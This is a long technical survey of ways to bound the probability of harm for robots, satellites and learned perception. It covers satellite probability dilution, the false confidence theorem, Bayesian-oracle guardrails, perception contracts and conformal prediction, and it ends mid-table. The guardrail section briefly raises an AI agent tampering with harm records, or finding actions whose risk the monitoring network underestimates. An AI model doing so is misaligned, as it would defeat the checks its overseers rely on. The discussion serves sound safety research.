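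Management scientists have argued about such cases since 1974, when Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* gave a chance-constrained example in which information had a negative value and perfect information was worth even less than a sample. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* criticised the broader conclusions Blau drew from it. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, Nau used a numerical example to show that the value of information was still hard to explain under chance constraints.

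### Choosing and combining the methods

| | Probabilistic model checking | Chance constraint | Limit on the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probability covers | Everything that can happen in a run from a stated start | One step or a whole plan, usually averaged over future observations | The states the robot may be in, given what it has observed |
| What the engineer must know | Transition and detection probabilities, or ranges for them | The distribution of errors, or a set that contains it | A prior over states, and the probability of each observation in each state |
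| Which error voids the result | A missing event, or a probability outside its range | The wrong spread or shape, especially for rare large errors | A wrong miss rate, or repeated looks wrongly treated as independent |
| Computing cost | Moderate for small models, but grows quickly with the number of state variables | Low with Gaussian errors, higher with weaker assumptions | High, and can grow exponentially with the length of the plan |
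| Most suitable problem | Checking a finished policy | Steering around obstacles in real time | Deciding whether to look, wait or act |

An engineer can use all three methods on the same robot. A belief-space planner might produce a rule that requires three clear looks. The model checker can then test that rule with the worst miss rate in the interval, 15.0%. The risk is 0.00034 per arrival and 0.00044 per crossing, so the rule passes both tests if the misses are independent. A chance constraint can control the robot's path across the road. If the engineer limits the risk from steering errors to 0.0006 for the whole crossing, the total risk is at most 0.00094 per arrival, by the union bound.

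Planners can also combine a limit on the current belief with a bound for the whole run. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) limits the average of the worst outcomes under the current belief, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. Unlike the probability of a collision, this measure reflects how bad the collision would be. The controller reapplies the limit at each step, and the paper derives a bound on the probability that all successive plans are safe. Pariente (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, applies the same measure to the cost of each step, because a belief can include dangerous states and still have a low average cost.

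The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already requires manufacturers of large aircraft to meet both kinds of limit. *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a calculation of the average probability per flight hour.

The rule adds requirements when two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that a catastrophe would still be unlikely if the hidden failure had already happened. For any one further failure, the hidden failures that could combine with it must have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Without these requirements, a rare hidden fault could leave an aircraft one failure away from disaster but barely affect the average.

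The FAA's extra limit applies when there is a fault that nobody has noticed, while a belief limit depends on what the robot has observed. A similar rule for the robot would limit the risk on days when its lens is dirty, even if the robot doesn't know it. If the dirty lens misses 30% of vehicles, the three-look rule has a risk of 0.0027 per arrival, so it would fail a limit of 0.001.

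## When a computed probability of harm can be trusted

All three methods approve an action when the computed probability of harm is low enough. That probability can be low because good data rule out the danger or because the data are too poor to locate it, a problem that satellite operators know well.

### Worse tracking, lower risk

When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, their operators estimate the risk of collision to decide whether to move one. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017), by Balch, Martin and Ferson, examines an odd feature of these estimates called *probability dilution*. Beyond a certain point, worse tracking data lower the computed risk.

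Let $R$ be the combined radius of the two satellites and $D$ the estimated distance by which they will miss each other. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of the error in their relative position, assumed equal in both directions across the plane where they pass. Analysts usually treat the true relative position as Gaussian and centred on the estimate. If the satellites are small compared with $S$, the collision probability is roughly the Gaussian density at the point of collision multiplied by the area $\pi R^2$:

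$$p \approx \frac{1}{2\pi S^2}\,e^{-D^2/2S^2}\times \pi R^2 = \frac{R^2}{2S^2}\,e^{-D^2/2S^2}.$$

A larger $S$ raises the risk by making an error as large as $D$ more plausible, but also lowers it by spreading the probability over a wider area. The table shows the result for an estimated miss distance of $5R$ and for an estimate that puts the satellites on a direct collision course.

| Tracking error $S$ | Computed risk, $D = 5R$ | Computed risk, $D = 0$ |
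|---|---|---|
| $2R$ | 0.55% | 12.5% |
| $3.5R$ | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| $10R$ | 0.44% | 0.5% |
| $50R$ | 0.02% | 0.02% |

For $D = 5R$, the risk peaks at $S = D/\sqrt{2} \approx 3.5R$. At $S = 10R$, the computed probability of safety is at least 99.5% regardless of the measurements. At $S = 50R$, the measurements hardly affect this probability.

Suppose an operator moves a satellite whenever the computed risk of collision exceeds 0.01%. If two satellites are heading for a dead-centre collision, the formula implies that the operator gets no warning with probability $2 \times 0.0001 \times S^2/R^2$. This probability is 2% at $S = 10R$ and 50% at $S = 50R$. Above about $S = 71R$, no measurement can trigger a warning.

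A robot can have the same problem. Suppose it last saw a cyclist in the middle of its 1 m wide path. If the standard deviation of the cyclist's position along the road is 0.5 m, the probability that the cyclist is in the path is 68%. If the robot loses track of the cyclist and the standard deviation grows to 10 m, that probability falls to 4%. A planner with a 5% chance constraint could then send the robot through the place where it last saw the cyclist. The Gaussian margin for a flat obstacle avoids this because everything beyond the obstacle's near edge counts as a collision, so the computed risk rises towards 50% as the uncertainty grows.

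### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace dilution to a general property of probabilities. Let $\theta$ be a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the satellites' true relative position, and let $Y$ be the data. From the data, an analyst computes a probability distribution $\Pi_Y$ over the possible values of $\theta$, for example with Bayes' rule. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, states the theorem for distributions with a bounded and continuous density. For every true value $\theta$, and for every $\varepsilon$ and $q$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ of possible values such that

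$$\theta \notin A \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{Y|\theta}\big\{\Pi_Y(A) \ge 1-\varepsilon\big\} \ge q.$$

The claim that $\theta$ lies in $A$ is false, yet the analyst gives it a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ in a fraction $q$ or more of repeated samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $q = 0.99$, there is some false claim that the analyst will consider at least 99% probable in at least 99% of samples.

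The proof uses a small ball around the true value. Because the density is bounded, the ball's probability shrinks to zero with its volume, so a small enough ball has a probability below $\varepsilon$ in at least a share $q$ of samples. Let $A$ be everything outside that ball. Then $A$ doesn't contain the true value, but it has a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ in those samples.

*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) explains how this happens in practice. A false claim can consist of many smaller false claims, none of which the data fully refute. For example, "the satellites will miss" covers a huge number of possible miss positions. When the data are poor, each position keeps a little probability, and together these add up to nearly 1.

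The false confidence theorem is easy to dismiss as trivial. As *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) acknowledges, the claim that $\theta$ differs from its true value is false but usually gets a probability of 1. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle.

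This is a fair description of the proof, but false confidence also affects claims that people care about. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) finds that the vulnerable claims are roughly those that place $\theta$ outside a convex region. "No collision" is such a claim, because it places the relative position outside a disc. Martin gives another example, estimating the ratio of a standard deviation to a mean from ten measurements when the true ratio was 10. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, a standard Bayesian analysis often gave a probability close to 1 to the false claim that the ratio was at most 9.

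### Leaving room for ignorance

The *Martin-Liu validity criterion* limits how often a method may strongly support a false claim. Write $b_Y(A)$ for the degree of belief in $A$ that the method computes from the data. The method is valid if

$$\sup_{\theta \notin A} P_{Y|\theta}\big\{b_Y(A) > 1-\varepsilon\big\} \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{for every } \varepsilon \text{ and every } A.$$

For instance, a valid method must not express more than 99% belief in any given false claim in more than 1% of samples. By the theorem, an ordinary probability distribution with a bounded density can't meet this requirement for every claim. A valid method has to let its beliefs in a claim and in the opposite claim add up to less than 1, with the remainder representing ignorance.

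Satellite operators can satisfy the criterion for the claim "no collision" by checking whether two *uncertainty ellipsoids* overlap. Each ellipsoid is a region around a satellite's estimated position that contains the true position with a known frequency. If the satellites are about to collide and both ellipsoids contain the true positions, the ellipsoids must overlap once the operator allows for the satellites' size. An operator who calls an encounter safe only when the ellipsoids don't overlap can therefore miss a collision only if at least one ellipsoid leaves out the true position. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations in each direction does so about 0.113% of the time, so the operator will miss at most 0.227% of impending collisions.

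Worse data enlarge the ellipsoids, so the operator calls fewer encounters safe. The 0.227% limit still holds, but there are many false alarms. At $S = 50R$, the ellipsoids overlap for any estimated miss distance up to at least $200R$, and nearly all of those encounters are harmless. A commenter on the LessWrong post accepts this as a consequence of poor data. If a tracker is accurate only to 100 m, operators who want to prevent approaches within 10 m have to avoid approaches within about 100 m, and most of their manoeuvres will be unnecessary.

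### Confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) reply in *Confidence in confidence distributions!* that an analyst can avoid dilution and still use a probability distribution. They build a *confidence distribution* for the distance directly, whereas the Bayesian calculation starts with a distribution over two-dimensional positions and converts it into one over distances. The confidence assigned to "the true distance is at most $r$" is the probability that satellites exactly $r$ apart would produce an estimated distance at least as large as the observed one.

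One simulation used satellites with a combined radius of 2.00 and a true miss distance of 1.99, so they only just collide, and drew 100,000 measurements at each noise level. As the noise increased, the Bayesian method, which used a flat prior, assigned a higher and higher probability to a miss. At every noise level, the confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only 5% of cases. In one example, with an estimated distance of 5.00 and a standard deviation of 2.50, the Bayesian probability of a collision was about 5%, while the confidence distribution gave 22%.

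Cunen and colleagues add that experienced risk assessors know about dilution. They use a high computed probability to identify dangerous encounters, but don't treat a low one as a guarantee of safety.

Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) continued the argument in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*. According to Lee and Lee (2023), in *Point mass in the confidence distribution*, the response maintained that confidence distributions are also at risk of false confidence. Lee and Lee disagree because the confidence distribution has a *point mass*, a lump of probability, at a distance of exactly zero, so it lacks the bounded density that the theorem requires.

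This avoids the theorem's conclusion when the true distance is zero, but not when it is positive. Lee and Lee acknowledge that if the true distance is 1, the confidence distribution still gives full confidence to the false claim that it is not 1. They consider this harmless because nobody is interested in such a claim. The confidence distribution meets the validity criterion for "no collision", the claim operators care about. Martin accepts the weaker requirement for a single application with a known question, but wants the full criterion for general-purpose software, whose users may ask about anything. The weaker requirement is enough for satellite operators, who always ask the same question.

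Neither a probability nor a confidence value can make up for missing information. In one of Lee and Lee's examples, the combined radius is 2, the estimated distance is 1 and the standard deviation is 100. The flat-prior probability of a collision is close to 0%, and the confidence in a collision is close to 100%. The high confidence means only that the measurement provides no evidence against a collision. With very noisy data, the confidence in a collision is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so an operator who moved a satellite whenever it was at least 5% would do so in about 95% of such encounters.

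Lee and Lee also criticise the belief functions that Martin and his co-authors prefer. Their *null belief theorem* states that, for any true value, some interval containing that value gets zero belief with any desired frequency. If the true distance equals the combined radius, the belief in a collision is zero half the time. Treating zero belief in a collision as evidence of safety would therefore be dangerous. The validity criterion does protect an operator who instead requires strong belief in "no collision".

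### Calibration over a prior

Many Bayesians see nothing wrong with the diluted figure. Several commenters on the LessWrong post point out that collisions are rare, so someone who knows almost nothing about two satellites should give a collision a low probability. If passing satellites really are spread evenly over the region consistent with the tracking data, about one in 5,000 encounters with $D = 5R$ and $S = 50R$ ends in a collision, and 0.02% is the correct frequency. The poor data still leave the operator no safer and unable to tell the one dangerous encounter from the 4,999 harmless ones.

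On this view, a method should be right on average over the cases that occur, but doesn't have to be right for every fixed truth. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) shows that Bayesian statements have this property if the prior matches the process that produces the true values, but can lose it if the prior is wrong. Liu and colleagues treat the false confidence theorem as an extreme case, in which the true value is always the same, so any prior that spreads its probability is wrong. Because analysts can seldom check a prior, they recommend adjusting Bayesian results until they hold for every fixed truth. The adjusted results then also hold under every prior, provided the model of the data is right.

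Martin agrees that false confidence is no concern with a genuine prior. If $\Pi(A)$ is the prior probability of $A$, then for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1,

$$P_Y\big\{\Pi_Y(A) > \Pi(A)/\varepsilon\big\} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $P_Y$ averages over the prior. If a collision has a prior probability of one in a million, its computed probability will exceed one in 10,000 in at most 1% of encounters. This is reassuring if the one in a million comes from records of real encounters. But a flat prior makes a collision improbable merely by spreading its probability over a large area. Precise data can still reveal a real collision course, but poor data can't overcome such a low starting point.

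### Beliefs based on real frequencies

The robot's belief at the kerb rests on better evidence than a flat prior, because the traffic figure and the detector's error rates are real frequencies. Its belief of 0.123% after two clear looks is therefore a real accident rate. If the robot knows how bad its detector is, a higher miss rate raises its belief after two clear looks, and a useless detector leaves it at 10%.

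Even so, the robot's belief fails the validity criterion. When a vehicle is coming, the detector misses it twice on 1% of arrivals, and the robot then believes with 99.877% probability that the road is empty. The criterion allows a false belief that strong on only about 0.123% of arrivals. A valid method could assign at most 99% belief to an empty road after two clear looks.

Even that lower figure can overstate how safe it is to cross. It would still be 99% on a road where a vehicle is coming 90% of the times the robot arrives, although 9.1% of crossings there would be dangerous. The criterion limits how often the robot overlooks a vehicle that is there. The decision to cross depends on how often a vehicle is there when the robot has seen none, and calculating that requires the traffic frequency.

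The frequency must also match the road the robot is on. If the robot moves to the busier road and keeps its old prior of 10%, it will still compute a risk of 0.123%, when the true risk is about 74 times higher.

Priors over models are harder to justify. The tester and the colleague gave a 10% miss rate different prior probabilities, and they had no record of similar detectors that could show who was right. The probability of harm averaged over models can then be low because someone gave the dangerous model too little prior probability.

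### A cautious maximum over theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) proposes replacing this average with a maximum. One of the theories is assumed to be right, but nobody knows which. If most of the others disagree with it, the average prediction may be too optimistic. The highest probability of harm that any theory predicts can't be lower than the true probability, but a single eccentric theory could then block every action. The paper's bounds therefore take into account how well each theory has predicted the data.

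The simplest result assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. It concerns the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough observations, this theory predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does, because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. But the result doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

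An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so Bengio and colleagues prove two further bounds that don't need independence. The notation is as follows:

- $i$ labels a theory on a finite or countable list, and an asterisk in place of $i$ marks the true theory.
- $w_i$ is the prior probability of theory $i$, and $w_i(t)$ is its posterior after $t$ observations.
- $h_i(t)$ is the probability of harm that theory $i$ predicts for the proposed action, given the situation and the observations so far.
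- $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound ever fails.

The proofs use the fact that the true theory is unlikely to lose much credibility. The reciprocal of its posterior never increases on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory therefore never falls below $\delta w_*$. The *weak bound* follows by dividing by this minimum:

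$$h_*(t) \;\le\; \sup_i \frac{w_i(t)\,h_i(t)}{\delta\,w_*}.$$

If $\delta = 0.01$ and the true theory has a prior of 0.01, the denominator is 0.0001, so the bound multiplies the largest product by 10,000. The bound guarantees a risk of at most 0.1% only if every product is at most one in ten million. The bound is often above 1, and in those cases it is useless.

The *improved bound* removes the multiplier. List the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all those above it. Call the resulting set $I^\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta w_*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

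$$h_*(t) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^\alpha} h_i(t).$$

This holds at every time and for every proposed action at once. The drawback now is that the set can be large. In the same example, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0001, so a theory with a posterior of only about 0.01% can be enough to block an action.

The tester's two theories each have a prior of 0.5. After 20 vehicles without a miss, the theory with a 10% miss rate has a posterior of about 13%. The two-look rule has a risk per arrival of 0.1% under that theory and 0.001% under the other. With $\delta = 0.01$, the weak bound on the risk is 2.6%. The improved bound is 0.1%, the higher of the two risks, because both theories stay in the set. The average risk over the two theories is 0.014%. After 56 vehicles without a miss, the tester could drop the 10% theory, and the improved bound would fall to 0.001%.

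The probability $1-\delta$ describes data produced by the true theory, so it is a confidence, not a credence. It holds for each theory on the list that might be true, but how loose the bound is depends on that theory's prior. Since nobody knows which theory is true, an engineer with a finite list would have to set $\alpha$ using the smallest prior on it. If the list covered a continuous range of miss rates, each exact rate would have a prior of zero, and neither bound would apply. Rounding the rates to whole percentages gives each one a positive prior, but then the true rate is probably not on the list.

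### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose one of ten slot-machine arms. Ten yes-or-no features described each arm, and its average reward was the number of features on a hidden list that the arm had. The agent initially considered all 1,024 possible lists equally likely. Each episode lasted at most 25 choices. If a reward exceeded a threshold near the best arm's average reward, the machine exploded and the episode ended.

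Before each choice, a guardrail blocked every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a set limit. The researchers compared four kinds of estimate over 10,000 episodes:

| Basis of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| The true theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no explosions with a low limit, many with a limit of 10% |
| Average over the posterior | No explosions with a low limit, frequent explosions with a higher one |
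| Bound for independent data | Very cautious, although its assumptions did not hold |
| Improved bound | Almost everything blocked when $\alpha$ was near 0, frequent explosions when it was near 1 |

For intermediate values of $\alpha$, the improved bound performed much like the average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. A guarantee with 99% confidence would need a much smaller $\alpha$, below about 0.00001, because each list has a prior of 1/1,024. At that level the guardrail is likely to block nearly everything. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the bound is safe than that it is useful.

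The results also show why an engineer should not judge a bound by how often it holds overall. With a large $\alpha$, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theory promised. But this was mostly for the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate mattered less. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low.

Even a perfect estimate limits the risk of only one action at a time. With a limit of 10% per action, up to about 93% of 25-action episodes could end in an explosion.

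### Theories that the data cannot separate

Harm records can be wrong, and an agent might even tamper with them. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that agree about everything except what counts as harm. One predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when the recording system registers it. As long as the recording system works, no observation can distinguish the two theories. An average of their predictions would therefore weight each theory by its prior, however much data the agent collected.

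The improved bound is more useful here. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are likely to stay in the set until the recorder first fails. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against the true theory, which could then drop out of the set.

The guardrail also needs accurate posteriors, and for large models it would probably have to estimate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting errors as an open problem, because an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. Another open problem is excessive caution, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

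### When no theory on the list is true

Both bounds require the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when it is missing, using a fair coin and two theories, one that favours heads and one that favours tails by the same amount. Each toss shifts the odds between the theories by a fixed factor. If the tosses continue forever, the posterior keeps swinging between the two theories, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

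If one theory is closer to the truth than the others, the posterior usually concentrates on it. The closest theory is the one with the smallest *relative entropy*, a measure of how much worse a theory predicts the observations than the truth does. That theory predicts the observations better than the others do, but it may still be badly wrong about harm.

Suppose both theories about the robot's detector assume independent misses, one with a miss rate of 1% and the other with 10%. In reality, a parked lorry causes all the misses by hiding 10% of oncoming vehicles during both looks. The posterior of the 10% theory approaches 1 as the data accumulate, even if the tester records pairs of looks, because that theory is closer to the truth. The higher of the two theories' risk estimates is only a tenth of the real risk.

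Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, such as a cautious account of one way an action could go wrong. That might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything, but in the robot example someone would still have to think of the lorry.

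## Bounding the error of learned perception and learned dynamics

An engineer without a theory of the detector can record its errors and bound them directly. The robot's 5 m safety distance already depended on such a bound, the limit $e$ on how far perception can overestimate a distance. Nobody can derive $e$ from the weights of a large network, so it has to come from data. The methods for obtaining it differ mainly in what they assume about situations the data don't include.

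### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* is a bound on perception error that is sufficient to prove the whole system safe. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map $M$ that gives, for each true state $x$, a set $M(x)$ of estimates. Let $h(x, w)$ be the estimate that perception returns in state $x$ under conditions $w$, such as the light and the weather. The contract has to meet two conditions:

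1. Conformance: $h(x,w)$ lies in $M(x)$ for every state and every set of conditions that the contract covers.
2. Correctness: the system would satisfy the safety property even if perception could return any estimate in $M(x)$ at every step.

For the robot's range sensor, $M(d)$ could be the interval from $d - e$ to $d + e$. Conformance then means the error never exceeds $e$, and correctness means the robot keeps its distance despite any error up to $e$. Widening the interval makes conformance easier to meet and correctness harder.

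If both conditions hold, the system is safe, because the proof covers every estimate the system will receive. Conformance has to hold only in states the system can reach. Those states depend on perception, so to avoid a circular argument, the engineer can start with a rough region that certainly contains them and then prove that the system stays in a much smaller one.

Software can prove correctness because the controller and the dynamics have known equations. Conformance involves a camera, the weather and a neural network, so researchers check it on data instead of proving it.

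### Learning and refining a contract

Li and colleagues sample states and lighting conditions and run the perception code on each. They fit one curve to the average estimate in each state and a second to the radius that contains a chosen share of the estimates. To relate the sample to the real share, they use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent estimates lies within the contract, the true share $p$ satisfies

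$$p \;\ge\; \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. A gap of one percentage point at 99.9% confidence requires about 34,500 samples. However, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before anyone sees the samples, and this algorithm measures conformance on the same samples it used for fitting. An engineer should measure it again on fresh ones.

A contract that covers every kind of light is often too wide to prove anything. The algorithm computes all the states the system could reach under the contract and checks whether they stay within the permitted region. If only some lie outside, it splits the set of starting states, drops lighting conditions with large errors and fits a new contract. If all lie outside at some moment, it reports a counterexample. Li and colleagues prove that the search ends, provided the contract converges to the actual perception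 as the conditions narrow and the system is not exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

The test case for this method was a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The perception code finds reference points on the runway and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft starts 2.3 km from touchdown, 120 m above the ground, and has to stay in a narrowing corridor. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a range of lighting in which the aircraft is safe if perception conforms to the contract. It had removed much of the dimmest and brightest light, as well as a patch of normal light in which glare from a low sun hid the reference points. It had kept a patch of dim light in which the same low sun made the runway visible.

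All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions stayed in the corridor, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions left it, so the refinement had removed conditions that were dangerous. It is harder to attribute the safety of the 30 landings to the proof, because the proof requires every estimate to conform to the contract and only 98.6% did. Each landing used about 1,000 estimates, so roughly 14 fell outside the contract. The aircraft probably stayed safe because a single bad estimate barely changes its course. The 30 safe landings alone show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate in the remaining conditions is below about 9.5%.

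In a second study, a simulated drone flew through a series of gates in fog and changing light. Its perception was so sensitive that the researchers aimed for only 70% conformance. The drone was safe in all 20 test flights under the conditions the algorithm kept, and unsafe in 19 of 20 flights under other conditions.

### From the estimate back to the state

A deployed robot can't look up $M(x)$, because it doesn't know $x$. An *inverse perception contract* starts from the estimate and returns a set of possible true values. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to output this set as an ellipsoid. The training penalised ellipsoids that left out the true value. It also penalised large ones, since a big enough ellipsoid would always contain the true value without usefully narrowing the possibilities.

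They tested it on a real quadcopter 36 cm across, which had to find a landing pad by camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. Most of the perception error arose because the camera and the system tracking the quadcopter's position were not synchronized. The true value fell outside the ellipsoids in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. The quadcopter landed safely when its controller used the ellipsoids and failed to land safely without them.

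Sun and colleagues' theorem accounts for the fitting of a contract to its own training data by adding a term proportional to $\sqrt{p/N}$, where $p$ is here the number of parameters in the network and $N$ the number of samples. This term can easily exceed 1 for a large network, in which case the theorem gives no information, so the result on separate test data is better evidence.

An inverse contract can also correct perception while a car is driving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) present a method that finds the states that could have produced the current estimate, picks the riskiest, and gives the controller the reading that perfect perception would return for that state. They prove that this keeps the car safe under two main assumptions: the set of possible states always contains the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier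 state is also safe in a less risky one.

The simulated car had to keep in its lane and avoid the car in front. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With two neural networks for perception, it was safe in 9. With the correction, it was safe in those 9 and in 33 of the other 45, and it took 2.8% longer on average.

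The researchers traced the remaining 12 failures to sets that left out the true state. On test data, the sets contained it 91.2% of the time. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering method and none with a second, although all the scenarios used the same perception networks. Steering affects which states a car reaches, so the first method may have taken the car into states that the sets were more likely to leave out. The assumption about risk is also difficult to satisfy in a lane, because a car at the left edge and a car at the right edge can be equally close to danger but need to steer in opposite directions.

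### Limits on how fast the error can change

Testing reveals the error only in the states tested. To bound it in between, an engineer can again assume a Lipschitz constant, this time a limit $L$ on how much the error changes per unit of change in the state. If a test in state $x_i$ gave an error of $\varepsilon_i$, the error in any other state $x$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon(x) \le \varepsilon_i + L\,\lVert x - x_i\rVert.$$

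Suppose the engineer tests the range sensor at every whole metre and never finds an error above 0.3 m. If the error changes by at most 0.1 m per metre, it can't exceed 0.35 m anywhere in the tested range, because every distance in that range is within half a metre of a tested one.

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) compares three error bounds for a robot that follows a planned path. The simplest is a single number for the whole tested region, so one spot with a large error can make the bound very large. The second takes the error at the planned position and adds $L$ times the distance by which the robot may stray. It is tight if the robot follows the plan closely, but grows linearly with that distance. The third takes the largest training error near the planned position and adds a fixed amount that depends on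 $L$ and the gaps between the training points.

The second and third bounds need a value for $L$, but the largest slope between any two tests cannot exceed the true constant and is usually smaller. Chou and colleagues therefore estimate $L$ with extreme value theory, which extrapolates a maximum from the largest values in samples. The probability that their estimate is high enough is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. A narrow band of glare between two test points could still cause an error that could not be predicted from the recorded slopes. The method also assumes that the noise-free image is a fixed function of the state and a few listed parameters, so mud on the lens has to be treated as bounded sensor noise.

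The planner keeps the robot inside a trusted region where the bounds apply. In tests with a simulated car, the car's final distance from the planned path averaged 0.175 times its initial distance. This ratio averaged 17.5 for a planner that ignored the trusted region, but it varied enormously between runs, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of that average. For a planner that respected the region but assumed perfect knowledge of the state, the ratio averaged 1.5.

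### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a bound that covers a new error with a chosen probability. It needs no Lipschitz constant and works for any distribution of errors. The engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Collect $n$ errors $E_1, \dots, E_n$ on data that played no part in training the network. These are the *calibration* errors.
2. Choose the permitted probability $a$ that the new error exceeds the bound.
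3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the one with rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a)\rceil$ as the bound $q$. The brackets mean "rounded up".

With 999 errors and $a = 0.01$, the rank is $1{,}000 \times 0.99 = 990$, so the bound is the 990th smallest error.

The proof requires the old errors and the new one to be *exchangeable*, which means that putting them in a different order wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent errors from one unchanging source have this property. Now add the new error $E_{n+1}$ to the list. No position is special, so its rank among the $n+1$ errors is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $n+1$. It is at most $q$ whenever its rank is at most $k$, and therefore

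$$P(E_{n+1} \le q) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-a.$$

Ties between errors can only raise this probability.

The probability is over the random draw of both the calibration errors and the new error. An engineer who uses the largest of 999 errors as the bound therefore gets a miss probability of at most 0.1%, averaged over possible calibration sets. But for a continuous distribution, the bound from any one set of 999 errors has a miss rate above 0.1% with probability $0.999^{999} \approx 37\%$. The scenario approach needed 6,905 samples to reduce that probability to 0.1%, while conformal prediction needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over calibration sets.

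### Coverage on average and in each state

The guarantee also averages over states. Suppose the perception system at the crossing reports a set of possibilities after one look. If the detector returns "clear", the set contains only "empty road", and if it returns "vehicle", the set contains both "empty road" and "vehicle". The set leaves out the truth only in the dangerous case, when the detector misses a vehicle. This happens on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of arrivals, so the set's coverage is 99%. But when a vehicle is coming, the set leaves it out 10% of the time.

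One fix is to calibrate only on dangerous cases. Prediction sets with 99% coverage on images that contain a vehicle must include "vehicle" for 99% of those images. With this detector, many sets would include "vehicle" even when the detector reports "clear", so the robot would cross less often. This fix assumes that the engineer can label the dangerous cases and has enough of them. The guarantee is also still an average over the group, so coverage may be much worse for vehicles in fog than for vehicles in general. An engineer can use smaller groups, but each needs its own calibration data, and no amount of data is enough to calibrate a separate group for every possible state.

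### Bounds for a whole run

Suppose a run has 100 steps and the engineer permits a 1% chance that any error exceeds its bound. Under the union bound, splitting that chance equally gives each step $a = 0.0001$. The rank $(n+1) \times 0.9999$ can't be larger than $n$, since there are only $n$ recorded errors. So $n$ must be at least 9,999, and with exactly that many, the bound is the largest recorded error. With fewer, the method gives no finite bound. The recorded errors also have to be exchangeable with the new one at each step. Errors on consecutive images of one van usually aren't, so in practice the engineer may need 9,999 separate runs.

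The engineer can instead treat each run as a single case, represented by its largest error, as in the scenario approach. For a 1% risk, 99 runs are then enough, but one difficult stretch of road determines the bound for the entire run.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (December 2025) combines the two ideas. The method divides the state space into regions and records the largest error in each region during each run. Each region gets its own conformal bound and a share of the permitted risk, so the union bound covers a few regions instead of many time steps. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries and shares, prioritising tight bounds in regions that the system visits often and early, because early uncertainty grows over the run. Software then computes every state the system could reach if each error stayed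 within the bound for its region. If none of those states is unsafe, the system is safe with at least the chosen probability.

One test used the car that has to rock its way out of a valley, with blurred camera images. The researchers recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them. At a total risk of 5%, a separate bound for every step would have required at least 1,799 runs to set, more than the 1,500 available. Seven regions that split the risk equally required only 139. The other test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that took a corner using LiDAR. The table compares the results with the smallest reachable sets from an existing method with time-varying bounds.

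| Test | Bounds depend on | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | State (7 regions) | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
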